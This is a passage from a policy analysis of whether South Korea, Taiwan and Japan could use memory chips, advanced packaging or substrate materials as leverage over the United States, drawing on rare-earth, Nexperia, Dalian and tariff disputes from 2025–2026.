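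In October, soon after the United States had extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries, China used the same approach again and announced controls on five more rare earths. It also copied US rules on foreign chips by covering goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains. After the Trump–Xi meeting, China postponed these controls for a year and the United States paused its subsidiary rule, as Sourceability's *Export controls on Nexperia fuel semiconductor supply chain risk* recounts.

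China gave up little. The April licences are still in force. On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause on the October controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). So Beijing can renew the threat if the talks go badly.

Still, both American concessions reversed measures that were only weeks or months old, so China mostly returned to where it had been before the United States escalated. The talks also covered tariffs and other trade issues, so rare earths were probably not the only reason for the autumn truce. The July exchange is better evidence because each side gave up one thing and got one in return.

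China could make this threat because it could withstand the consequences. Its economy is large enough to absorb American tariffs, it doesn't depend on the United States for its defence, and it earns very little from rare earths. Stopping exports harms China far less than it harms the manufacturers that need them.

### Which cases resemble memory chips?

The table compares the disputes by how easily the target could replace the supply, who stood to lose more, and whether the supplier could hold out.

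| Supplier and product | Could the target replace it? | Who stood to lose more? | Could the supplier hold out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: ASML machines | Not the EUV machines | The Netherlands, once the US retaliated | Probably not | Adopted the controls Washington wanted |
| Japan: chip chemicals | Hydrogen fluoride yes, photoresist barely | South Korea, though actual losses were small | Yes, for 44 months | Little clear gain |
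| China: Nexperia's chips | Not within weeks | Carmakers | Yes | Dutch suspended their order after 50 days |
| China: rare earths | Not quickly | The United States | Yes | US dropped one control and paused another |

Politically, South Korea looks most like the Netherlands. It is an American ally, and its memory makers use American equipment and technology that Washington could withhold. But the ASML dispute was about sales to China, while a threat over high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would concern sales to American companies. Halting HBM sales would also hurt the United States more directly than a Dutch halt on EUV machines. Most of those machines go to TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, so a Dutch halt would hurt Taiwan and South Korea first, whereas Nvidia and other American designers buy nearly all HBM.

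Photoresist is the closest commercial parallel to HBM. Japan supplied 94% of South Korea's photoresist imports, and South Korean companies earn about four fifths of the world's HBM revenue. Korean chipmakers responded to their dependence by building up stocks. American companies would want to do the same, but they would struggle while HBM is sold out, so a South Korean threat would be harder to prepare for now than after the shortage ends. Japan's experience also suggests that even a threat that is never carried out would encourage buyers to fund other suppliers. That response would be slower for HBM, because new factories take far longer to build than South Korea took to find more hydrogen fluoride.

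The Nexperia dispute is a poor guide to how quickly a halt in HBM supplies would hurt AI companies, because a car factory stops when it runs out of chips, whereas an AI company can keep using the accelerators it has. The dispute is more useful for understanding why the location of factories matters. South Korea has both the headquarters and most of the HBM plants, so it would not face the Dutch problem of controlling a company on paper while another state controlled the production.

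Withholding HBM would hurt South Korea more than restricting rare earths hurts China, because Samsung and SK hynix earn a great deal from HBM and South Korea relies on the United States for its defence. China's example might still encourage a South Korean government that was considering a threat, since rare earths, like HBM, are hard to replace. But even China, which can absorb far more retaliation, has won only limited concessions. For example, it has not persuaded Washington to lift the controls on HBM.

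## What could South Korea gain or lose by withholding memory?

In November 2026 chips made up 51.8% of South Korea's exports, or $63 billion out of $121.6 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. The share was 24% in 2025, based on totals in CSIS's essay *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power*. A government that stopped all memory exports to pressure Washington would risk about half of the country's export earnings, while a ban on HBM alone would cost much less.

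### What would a ban cost at home?

Chips accounted for about three quarters of South Korea's export growth over the year to November, and Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026) puts exports at about half of the economy. Without chip exports, November's $48.6 billion trade surplus would have been a $14.4 billion deficit, if imports had stayed the same.

The state budget depends on chips too. SK hynix made an operating profit of $62.8 billion in the third quarter. Taxed at South Korea's top national corporate rate of 25%, that profit would bring in about $15.7 billion before deductions and credits.

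It is harder to tell how much of the memory goes to American buyers. South Korea's total exports in November were $26.2 billion to the United States and $30.6 billion to China, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). Four American chip designers end up with nearly all HBM, but most of it goes first to packaging plants elsewhere in Asia, so it doesn't appear in the U.S. figure.

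HBM is a surprisingly small part of South Korea's chip exports. Bernstein puts the two Korean firms' HBM revenue at $16.3 billion for the third quarter, or $5.4 billion a month, which is roughly a tenth of the total. SK hynix's profit and 80% margin imply revenue of about $78 billion for the quarter, of which HBM brought in $7.6 billion.

The companies could also recover much of the lost revenue by making ordinary DRAM on the same wafers. HBM takes about 22% of the three big makers' DRAM wafers, and SK hynix probably uses at least that share. Even if a quarter of SK hynix's revenue came from flash memory, HBM would provide only about 13% of its DRAM revenue. An HBM wafer therefore seems to earn about half as much as an ordinary DRAM wafer. This reflects the shortage. 박 (2026) reports in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* that the contract price of a common 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from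 $45 in July to $51 in November.

Switching from HBM to ordinary DRAM would take months, and DRAM prices would fall because the extra wafers could raise the three makers' output by more than a fifth. Samsung and SK hynix would have to return deposits and might owe damages to their HBM customers. Even so, lost HBM sales would probably be a small part of what a ban cost South Korea. A ban on all memory would rule out switching to ordinary DRAM.

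South Korea therefore does better on two of Dylan Rogers's three conditions for leverage than its export figures suggest. American companies could not replace its HBM within a year or two, and a one-year halt would set the world's AI computing capacity back by about eight months. The direct loss to Korean sellers would be modest. South Korea is weakest on the third condition, which is whether it could hold out once the United States retaliated.

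### How could the United States retaliate?

Korean memory factories need American machines, spare parts and servicing, which Washington could cut off. It would normally hesitate because American companies need the memory. If Seoul had already stopped HBM sales, Washington would have less reason to keep the HBM lines running, though a broad equipment ban would still worsen the shortage of ordinary memory. SK hynix would risk about $71 billion of other quarterly revenue to withhold $7.6 billion of HBM.

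The United States could also stop sales of chip-design software, as it briefly did with China in 2025. That would delay new products, including the custom logic dies at the base of newer HBM stacks, but would not affect existing ones.

South Korea's own AI plans depend on American accelerators. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the South Korean government and to companies including Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver. The Commerce Department could require a licence for such shipments, as it did for five other countries in November 2026. It could also restrict access to American models, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

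Withholding memory could also strain South Korea's military alliance with the United States. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, and the country relies on the American nuclear umbrella against North Korea. Washington is unlikely to withdraw the troops over a trade dispute, because that would weaken the United States against China. But an American president could alarm South Korean voters and investors just by questioning the commitment. South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines, which Washington backed in November 2025, also depends on American cooperation over fuel.

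The United States already uses tariffs. In March 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an inquiry into excess manufacturing capacity abroad with its *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026). Section 301 lets USTR impose duties in response to trade practices it considers unreasonable. The resulting duties would partly replace ones that the Supreme Court struck down in February, according to The Korea Times' *US poised to unveil new tariffs targeting S. Korea* (2026).

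On 25 November USTR found that South Korea was among 14 economies with such practices. One of its main examples was a planned chipmaking hub in the south-west, for which Samsung and SK hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won ($299 billion) (Yi, 2026, *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*). USTR proposed a total tariff of up to 15% on Korean goods, which could rise to 25% if talks fail. The 15% would consist of an existing 12.5% duty over forced labour and up to 2.5 percentage points more (The Korea Times, 2026, *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling*).

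If the higher rate applied to everything South Korea sells to the United States, the extra ten points would come to about $2.6 billion a month at November's level of trade. The real figure would be lower because the new duty excludes chips, cars, steel and other goods that have separate tariffs under Section 232, a national-security law (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*). American importers would also bear part of the cost.

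President Trump said on 4 December that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) describes this as renewed pressure on both Korean memory makers. At 300%, a $100 chip would cost an American importer $400. But a tariff on chips shipped directly from South Korea would not cover the HBM that goes to Taiwan for packaging, and Nvidia and its customers would bear the cost of a tariff on the memory inside finished accelerators.

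A Korean industry official in *美, 호남 반도체 클러스터 지목…'과잉생산 관세' 韓 산업계 새 변수* (박, 권 and 황, 2026) similarly calls extra chip tariffs unlikely because American technology companies would have to pay more. South Korea is more exposed in other trade. Two days before the USTR announcement, 22 members of the US House of Representatives complained to the agency's head about South Korean plans to regulate online platforms.

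Washington accused South Korea of building too many chip factories at a time when SK hynix said it had effectively sold out until 2029. So the memory shortage has not made American officials noticeably cautious about pressing Seoul. They may not expect Seoul to withhold memory, or they may see tariff threats as a way to get more factories in the United States.

### The Dalian dispute

In 2026 SK hynix tried to trade a large investment in the United States for permission to equip a factory in China. It didn't get permission and dropped the investment.

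The factory, in Dalian in north-east China, makes flash memory. SK hynix agreed to buy it from Intel for $9 billion in 2020 and took control shortly before the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Washington at first exempted foreign-owned plants. In 2023 it expanded SK hynix's status as a "validated end user", which in effect let the company bring in American machines indefinitely, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026).

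SK hynix built a second production building, Mod B, in Dalian in 2023 but left part of it empty because the memory market had slumped. At the end of 2025 the Commerce Department replaced the company's old status, which it called a loophole, with annual licences. These limit how many machines the company can bring in and don't allow any for expansion or upgrades.

By 2026 the memory shortage had raised flash prices, and SK hynix wanted to fill the empty cleanroom space at its Dalian plant. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, was also considering building two flash factories in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion, and the total could eventually reach $100 billion. Income from Dalian would help pay for them. *SK하이닉스, 美 공장 건설 조건으로 中 장비 반입 허가 요구* (권, 2026) cites a Reuters report from 14 October that SK hynix had made the Dalian licences a condition of building in the United States. SK hynix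 told Reuters it was not trying to expand capacity, and argued that it would only be installing machines in an existing cleanroom.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met Solidigm executives in late August and seemed eager to make the project work, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Nearly ten meetings followed, and the company drafted several versions of its applications with the department's help. But in late October Jeffrey Kessler, the department's under secretary, repeated that he did not want more American tools going to China to expand or upgrade production. Commerce never formally refused, and the Treasury, which would have had to waive separate investment rules, waited for it to decide.

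Solidigm also lost its other source of money on 23 October, when SK hynix suspended plans to list the subsidiary on the American stock market, citing market conditions. South Korean authorities had worried that the listing could harm SK hynix's shareholders, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026).

Solidigm told New York officials on 3 December that it was withdrawing, and gave up its option to lease the land. The licences had still not arrived, and a federal tax credit for such factories was about to expire. *SK hynix drops $45 billion NAND factory plan in upstate New York* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that one person familiar with the decision also blamed a slowing flash market. SK hynix said only that Solidigm was reviewing its options and had no firm plans, according to 김's *SK하이닉스, 美 60조원 낸드 공장 계획 철회* (2026).

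The administration had been demanding this kind of investment, yet it would not relax its controls on China to get it. Since an offer of $45 billion in new factories did not secure a licence to fill part of a building, a demand that affected American control over frontier AI would probably need far stronger pressure behind it.

A government threatening to withhold HBM might get a different answer, because flash is easier to do without than HBM and SK hynix was offering a benefit rather than threatening a loss. The company may also have wanted the New York plants less by December, when flash prices were falling.

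The dispute also shows how easily Washington could retaliate. In November, SK hynix was still negotiating its 2027 licence for the equipment that keeps the existing Dalian lines running. Samsung's flash plant in Xi'an and SK hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi face the same problem because both companies lost their open-ended permission. Washington could let a licence lapse without passing a new law, and this would hurt American AI companies far less than cutting off the HBM factories in South Korea.

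### What could China do?

Beijing would have no reason to punish South Korea for withholding memory from the United States. Chinese pressure instead discourages Seoul from cooperating more closely with Washington. After Seoul agreed in 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system, China restricted group tours to South Korea and closed most of the Chinese stores owned by Lotte, the retailer that had provided the land.

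China could now pressure the Korean memory plants on its territory through inspections, taxes or permits, or delay exports of the rare earths and bonding technology that Korean companies use. Either step would also hurt China, because its electronics makers need ordinary Korean memory and Chinese companies can't yet supply enough.

South Korea depends less on its trade surplus with China than it once did. According to CSIS, its surplus with China and Hong Kong fell from $99.7 billion in 2018 to $19.6 billion in 2025, as Chinese companies displaced Korean ones in electronics, electric vehicles and batteries. But exports to China reached a record $30.6 billion in November, and chips drove much of that. If South Korea lost the American market, it could not count on China to make up for it, because selling HBM there would break US export rules.

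### Whose memory is it?

The chips South Korea would be withholding belong to Samsung and SK hynix, private companies in which foreign investors have long held about half of the shares. The National Pension Service, a state-run fund, holds less than a tenth of each. SK hynix also listed shares on Nasdaq in July 2026, so American investors and courts now have a more direct interest in how it treats its customers.

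Many of those customers have long-term contracts, some with deposits. Nvidia also works with the memory makers on each new generation well before it goes on sale. A company that broke off supply could lose both the current order and its place in the next design. The government could still try to restrict exports, but its legal grounds for doing so are uncertain.

Withholding memory would also conflict with the government's own account of the industry. In response to the American tariff inquiry, the trade ministry argued that companies' investment decisions and market demand drive production, according to *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (Lee, 2026). Three days later President Lee Jae Myung told reporters, "We're past the point where we can simply leave things to companies". He was defending state help with land, power and water for new factories, which is very different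 from directing exports. But if Seoul banned HBM sales, it would give USTR evidence that the state controls the industry.

Neither the government nor the two companies seem to have publicly raised the idea of withholding memory. The ministry has instead told Washington that Korean exports and investment strengthen American manufacturing and supply chains. Its stated aims are modest. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said keeping the 15% tariff would be "more than a good result".

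### What has supplying memory bought?

South Korea has gained a good deal from cooperating with the United States, but it has also paid for it. In 2025 it pledged to invest $350 billion, with $200 billion in cash, capped at $20 billion a year, and $150 billion for shipbuilding. In return, the United States lowered its general tariff on Korean goods and its tariff on Korean cars, both from 25% to 15%.

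One way to separate the effect of memory from that of the money is to check whether countries without a memory industry got the same terms.

| What South Korea got | Who else got something similar | What probably bought it |
|---|---|---|
| A general tariff of 15% | Japan and the EU | The investment pledge |
| A promise on chip tariffs | Japan and the EU, in different forms | Mostly the pledge, with some help from the size of its chip trade |
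| More than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs | The United Arab Emirates negotiated for up to 500,000 a year | Money, perhaps with faster delivery because of memory |
| OpenAI data-centre projects | The Emirates and Norway | Memory, at least in part |
| A place in Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group | Australia and Israel, among others | Its technology industry as a whole |

South Korea's 15% tariff rate has little to do with memory. Japan has no HBM maker, yet it pledged $550 billion and got the same rate. The promise on chips gives South Korea terms no worse than its competitors'. *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* (Stan, 2026) calls this parity rather than exemption. Even parity may require more investment, since Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would pay no duty and others should expect one (The Korea Times, 2026,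 *Lutnick*).

The United States has treated memory chips more leniently than its threats suggested. *12.5% 강제노동 관세 피한 반도체…다음 관문은 美 과잉생산 조사* (김, 2026) reports that July's forced-labour duty left out the main Korean memory chips, and that November's proposal also left out chips. The United States may have held back because it depends on Korean memory, and duties would raise the cost of AI data centres. But November's exemption covers goods from every country in the inquiry and extends to steel and cars, so it is weak evidence of a concession to South Korea.

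The OpenAI agreements are the best evidence that South Korea can use its memory supply to gain something in return. In October 2025 Samsung and SK signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, with projected demand of up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. In the same set of deals, OpenAI agreed to explore building data centres with them in South Korea. Because these agreements were made together, OpenAI's need for memory probably helped bring the projects to the country. However, letters of intent are not binding, and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to expand in South Korea, where it has many paying users.

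Memory has probably helped South Korea most in dealings with American companies, which need particular parts by particular dates. Money can explain most of the concessions South Korea has won from the American government.

### A partner or a replaceable supplier?

CSIS argues that HBM already gives South Korea more influence than an ordinary exporter has. Nvidia designs its accelerators around HBM, so replacing it would mean redesigning chips, software, packaging and data centres. CSIS argues that South Korea should tie itself closely to the American AI industry, help write the technical standards, and get lasting access to frontier models in return. It warns that if South Korea only sells parts, its industry will become "ultimately substitutable".

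The argument treats Korean HBM as if it were the only HBM. Nvidia would find it very hard to do without HBM, but Micron also makes it to the same industry standard. Once Micron had enough factories, Nvidia could replace a Korean supplier without redesigning its data centres. South Korea's position therefore depends on its share of production and its lead in quality, both of which competitors can reduce. Custom base dies could make that position last longer, because a customer would have to design and test a new die before switching suppliers.

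CSIS considers hedging between Washington and Beijing a mistake because the United States offers advanced science, capital and demand that China increasingly cannot. These are strong reasons for close alignment.

But alignment preserves Korean influence only if the United States keeps needing South Korea. Washington mainly wants chip factories in the United States, and a large DRAM factory there would reduce the dependence that gives it a reason to consult South Korea. SK hynix's $4 billion plant in Indiana poses less risk to that influence, because it will package dies that the company makes in South Korea. According to Lee's report on the tariff dispute, the plant is targeted to mass-produce next-generation HBM in the second half of 2029, a year after production was previously due to begin.

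The Dalian talks also point to a risk in the CSIS plan, which proposes that South Korea help rebuild American industry in exchange for durable access to AI. SK hynix offered factories but could not get a licence to fill the empty space in its Dalian plant. South Korea would be safer investing in stages, with each stage depending on what it had received so far.

### Would quieter steps work better?

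A threat is easier to believe when South Korea would lose little by carrying it out. Suppose the United States would lose 60 from a full HBM ban, in the units of the earlier example, but Washington thinks a ban is 5% likely. The expected loss is 3, so the threat could win only a concession worth less than that. A delay in deliveries might cause a loss of just 6, but if Washington thought it 60% likely, the expected loss would be 3.6, making the smaller threat worth slightly more.

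The memory shortage gives Samsung and SK Hynix some room to bargain, because they have not yet committed all their future output. Either could offer earlier delivery or a larger allocation to customers that send accelerators to Korean buyers or build data centres in South Korea. The government could encourage such terms with tax breaks, land and electricity, without ordering anyone to break a contract.

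Delivery priority suits commercial demands better than political ones. Nvidia can promise GPUs, and OpenAI can promise a data centre, but neither can promise that a future American government will keep exporting models. The terms would also have to comply with competition law, especially if the two Korean memory makers adopted them together.

If Seoul wants something from the American government, its better option may be to delay the transfer of DRAM know-how to a wafer factory in the United States, if South Korea's technology-transfer law covers that know-how. Officials could decide slowly, much as the Commerce Department did over Dalian, and tie approval to assured access to American models. Delay would do South Korea little harm, because the factory would otherwise compete with those at home. But Washington could respond just as quietly by not signing the 2027 licences for the Korean plants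 in China.

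## What leverage does advanced packaging give Taiwan and Japan?

HBM can't be used until an advanced packaging plant joins it to a processor. TSMC does this work in Taiwan, so most HBM is sent there. If Taiwan stopped its packaging plants, it would block the same accelerators that South Korea could block by withholding its HBM, though one step later in production. It would also block accelerators that use Micron's memory.

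A one-year halt in Korean memory production would set the world's AI computing capacity back by a little over eight months. The same formula gives about ten months for a halt in Taiwanese packaging, if a tenth of the usual work continued elsewhere. Memory stacks and logic dies would pile up during the halt, and packaging firms could then clear the backlog only as fast as their spare capacity allowed.

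### How much packaging capacity is there?

In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported a forecast that TSMC's CoWoS capacity would reach 90,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives higher estimates of 120,000 to 140,000 for 2026, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028.

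Memory had become the tighter limit by late 2025, but packaging was still in short supply. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TrendForce cites investors who put the packaging shortfall at about 20% in June and expected it to halve by the end of the year.

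Wafer counts overstate the growth, because packages are getting bigger. Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the area of a single lithography exposure (a reticle). According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on that call, TSMC is developing nine-reticle and fourteen-reticle versions. By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 17 five-reticle packages, 9 nine-reticle packages or 6 fourteen-reticle packages. If every customer moved from five reticles to nine while TSMC doubled its wafer capacity, the number of packages would rise by only about 6%, though each would hold more silicon. TSMC is also working on rectangular panels, which waste less space at the edges than round wafers. TrendForce expects mass production on panels in 2028 or 2029.

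TSMC has advanced packaging plants in six parts of Taiwan and had none running abroad in mid-2026, according to *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* (赵, 2026). It plans to build 13 more chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas over the next several years.

### Do chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan?

In July 2026, TSMC had just made its first Nvidia GB300 processors in Arizona. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that they still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reports the same for every Blackwell die from the site.

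The United States has paid for a chip factory but can't finish the factory's most important AI products at home. Several companies are trying to change that.

| Replacement | Location | Published capacity | Start | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Arizona | None | No firm date | TSMC's American customers |
| Amkor | Arizona | 25,000 wafers a month in the first phase | Early 2028 | TSMC, Apple, Nvidia |
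| ASE and other contract packagers | Mostly Taiwan | 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month | Running | Designers that TSMC can't fully serve |
| Samsung | Mostly South Korea | None | Running | Smaller designers, such as Rebellions |
| Intel (EMIB) | New Mexico and Malaysia | None | Running | Mainly Intel itself |

### TSMC and Amkor in Arizona

In July, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. The money will pay for chip factories and packaging plants, but Wei declined to give a schedule. TSMC had already applied for a permit for the first of two Arizona packaging plants.

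Amkor, an American contract packager, is further along. In October 2024, Amkor and TSMC signed a first memorandum about packaging chips in Peoria, Arizona (Amkor and TSMC, 2024). In June 2026, they turned this into a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor (TSMC and Amkor, 2026). The first phase of Amkor's Arizona campus should reach 25,000 wafers a month, with production starting to ramp up in early 2028, according to *Amkor Unveils $7B Arizona Packaging Campus With 25k Wafers/Month Capacity*, a brief item on an investment site.

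That would be about 9% of the combined capacity of TSMC and Amkor in 2028. The five AI developers with the most computing power used about 38% of what was running worldwide at the end of 2025, so if they bought everything Amkor could package during a halt in Taiwan, they would get roughly a quarter of their usual supply of new accelerators.

Amkor (2026) announced in September that customers had already committed to more than the first phase could handle. A second phase will nearly triple the cleanroom space, from 33,000 to 93,000 square metres, by the end of 2029. At the same output per square metre, the whole campus could process about 70,000 wafers a month, around half of what TSMC can process now.

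### Contract packagers, Samsung and Intel

ASE, the largest contract packager, takes on work that TSMC has no room for. TrendForce's figures for contract packagers as a group imply that TSMC has about 70% of this kind of capacity, well below the 90% on which packaging's very high concentration score is based. But ASE is Taiwanese and does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, so a chip designer that moves there from TSMC reduces its dependence on TSMC but not on Taiwan. UMC, another overflow supplier that AsiaAI.FYI mentions, is also Taiwanese.

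Samsung can make the logic die, the memory and the package, which should appeal to a customer struggling to coordinate three suppliers. So far it has mostly attracted smaller chip designers, such as the Korean start-up Rebellions and Japan's Preferred Networks. If Nvidia switched to Samsung, it would have to requalify its packages there and would rely on South Korea for packaging as well as memory.

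Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) is the most serious technical rival. Intel embeds small pieces of silicon in the substrate only where two dies meet, rather than placing a large interposer under the dies, so wafer size doesn't limit the package. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through those pieces to deliver power to demanding memory such as HBM4.

Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) calls Intel's EMIB proven and commercial, but says that Intel still has to deliver on time, solve problems with heat and integration, and sign up major partners, such as Google and the chip designer MediaTek. Switching an accelerator from CoWoS to EMIB also requires its designer to lay out the connections again and retest the whole package.

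Any newcomer has to match TSMC's packaging yield, which is above 98% according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). Packaging comes last, so a failure there can destroy working logic and memory chips. A new plant that started at a 90% yield would produce about 8% fewer accelerators than TSMC from the same amount of HBM, a serious disadvantage while HBM is sold out.

The replacements are real, then, but hardly any of them will help before 2028.

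### TSMC's interests and Taiwan's

TSMC doesn't seem to mind losing some packaging work. When an analyst asked about EMIB-T in July, Wei welcomed it because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers, which make up most of its business. One broker estimates that packaging will provide just over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2026. In October, Wei said that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, but he was talking about capacity in general.

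Where packaging happens matters much more to Taiwan's government than to TSMC. As long as chips made in Arizona have to return to Taiwan for packaging, an American chip factory does little to reduce American dependence on Taiwan. TSMC could profit even if Amkor and Intel did half the packaging, but Taiwan would lose one of its two sources of leverage over the supply of accelerators. The other is making the logic dies, which is harder to move. Wei said it takes about five years to choose a process, design for it and bring it into production.

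*TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly in October. For example, Wei said TSMC was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, but only if TSMC ran the plant. This bargaining power gets TSMC better terms from its customers, but it gets Taiwan nothing from Washington.

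### Could Taiwan withstand a dispute?

Taiwan would lose more than South Korea from a halt. The two Korean memory makers earned about $16 billion from HBM in the third quarter of 2026 and could move those wafers to ordinary DRAM. TSMC earned $46.7 billion in the same quarter, 68% of it from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI accelerators and server processors. TSMC would also lose sales of many logic dies under a ban on packaging alone, because customers would have no use for them. TSMC has no comparable market to switch to, because phone makers could not absorb that many advanced chips.

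Taiwan also depends more heavily on American protection. It lacks the defence treaty and American troops that South Korea has. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to making defensive weapons available but not to fighting, and almost no other country will sell Taiwan major arms. An American president could frighten Taipei without imposing sanctions, simply by delaying an arms shipment or making a careless remark.

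Many people in Taiwan nevertheless see chips as a source of safety. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. The argument is that China would hesitate to attack because it needs Taiwan's electronics industry, and that the United States would help defend Taiwan for the same reason.

Critics raise two main objections. The first is that China's claim to Taiwan is political, and its leaders might accept enormous economic damage to enforce it, especially once export controls have cut them off from the best chips. The second is that dependence motivates the US government to build factories at home at least as much as to defend the ones in Taiwan. American policy since 2020 fits the second objection well, and Taiwan strengthens the case for building factories in Arizona whenever it advertises its importance.

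Even if the shield works, it would be a poor basis for threats against the United States. It relies on Americans wanting to protect Taiwan's factories, and if Taiwan's government withheld accelerators from the United States, it would give Americans a reason to see those factories as a danger.

### Keeping the best technology at home

Taiwan's government has tried to slow the loss of its position. Officials describe an "N-2" rule, under which TSMC's foreign plants must stay two generations behind its most advanced process at home. TSMC expects to start making 3-nanometre chips in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years after it started in Taiwan. The rule is harder to apply to packaging, because packaging doesn't advance in the same numbered generations.

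Taipei can also review large investments abroad, but so far it has approved the important ones. In July its Department of Investment Review approved $20 billion for TSMC's Arizona subsidiary to build a chip factory and an advanced packaging plant (Han 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*). Taiwan could have delayed the packaging plant, which would end the need to fly chips from Arizona back to Taiwan. It probably judged that a quarrel with Washington would do it more harm than the plant would.

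The January 2026 trade deal pushes in the same direction. The United States agreed to lower its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. While a Taiwanese company is building a chip plant in the United States, it can import chips equal to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying any national-security duty on them. After the plant opens, the limit falls to 1.5 times.

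For a plant that will make 100,000 wafers a year, the allowance is 250,000 during construction and 150,000 afterwards, so a company has to keep building to prevent its allowance from shrinking.

Taiwan got the same 15% tariff rate as Japan, South Korea and the EU, so its near-monopoly did not get it a lower one. It may have done better on chips, where it won a defined duty-free quota, while South Korea got a promise of terms no worse than its competitors'. Taiwan also rejected the most ambitious American demand, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's proposal to move 40% of its chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible.

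American pressure has continued. On 4 December President Trump attended the ground-breaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona chip factory, on a site that will hold 12 chip and packaging plants. Faisal (2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*) reports that Trump put the total investment at $365 billion, while TSMC said it was still $265 billion.

### Taiwan's curbs on South Africa

Taiwan has threatened to restrict chip exports over a political dispute at least once. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and told it to leave the capital, Pretoria. In September 2025 Taiwan announced that exporters would need approval to send South Africa 47 kinds of product, including chips. The rule was to take effect after 60 days.

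Taiwan suspended it two days later, saying that South Africa had asked for talks. The threat therefore led to talks quickly and with almost no loss to Taiwan, but it did not restore the office's old status, at least not then. South Africa could also have retaliated, since it is a major source of platinum-group metals, which chipmakers need.

The episode shows that Taipei has the legal tools and will sometimes use them. It is weak evidence of how Taiwan would act in a dispute with the United States, because South Africa buys few chips from Taiwan and does nothing for its defence, so Taiwan risked very little. When Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its export-control list in June 2025, it was acting in line with US policy.

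### Japan's less visible inputs

Packaging plants in Taiwan, Arizona and New Mexico all depend on Japanese suppliers. Disco makes most of the machines that grind wafers thin and cut them into dies. A handful of Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced photoresists. Two materials in the substrate, the board beneath the dies, are even more concentrated:

- Ajinomoto, best known for food seasoning, makes more than 95% of the insulating film that separates the layers of copper wiring.
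- Nitto Boseki, or Nittobo, makes roughly 90% of the special glass cloth that stops the core of the substrate from warping as it heats up.

Intel's packaging would probably increase this dependence, because EMIB puts its silicon bridges in the substrate, which must be large and very flat. A customer that moved from TSMC to Intel would rely less on Taiwan and more on Japan.

Other companies, including some in Taiwan and China, make similar film and cloth, but approving a new material is slow. The substrate maker, the packaging firm and the chip designer each have to test it through repeated heating and cooling, because a small difference in expansion can crack a joint months later. Approval probably takes a year or more for either material, and longer for the largest packages, but this is still much faster than building a memory factory.

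### Is a small input a better bargaining tool than a large one?

The film is certainly cheaper to withhold than HBM. Epoch AI's "other parts" category, which includes the substrate, circuit board and final assembly, made up 10% of the cost of AI chip components at the end of 2025, and the film is only one ingredient of the substrate. If we assume that the film accounts for 1% of component costs, each dollar of it that Japan withheld would hold up $100 of components. Each dollar of HBM withheld would hold up only about $1.60, because HBM accounts for 63% of costs. Japan could therefore carry out a threat at little direct cost, which makes the threat easier to believe.

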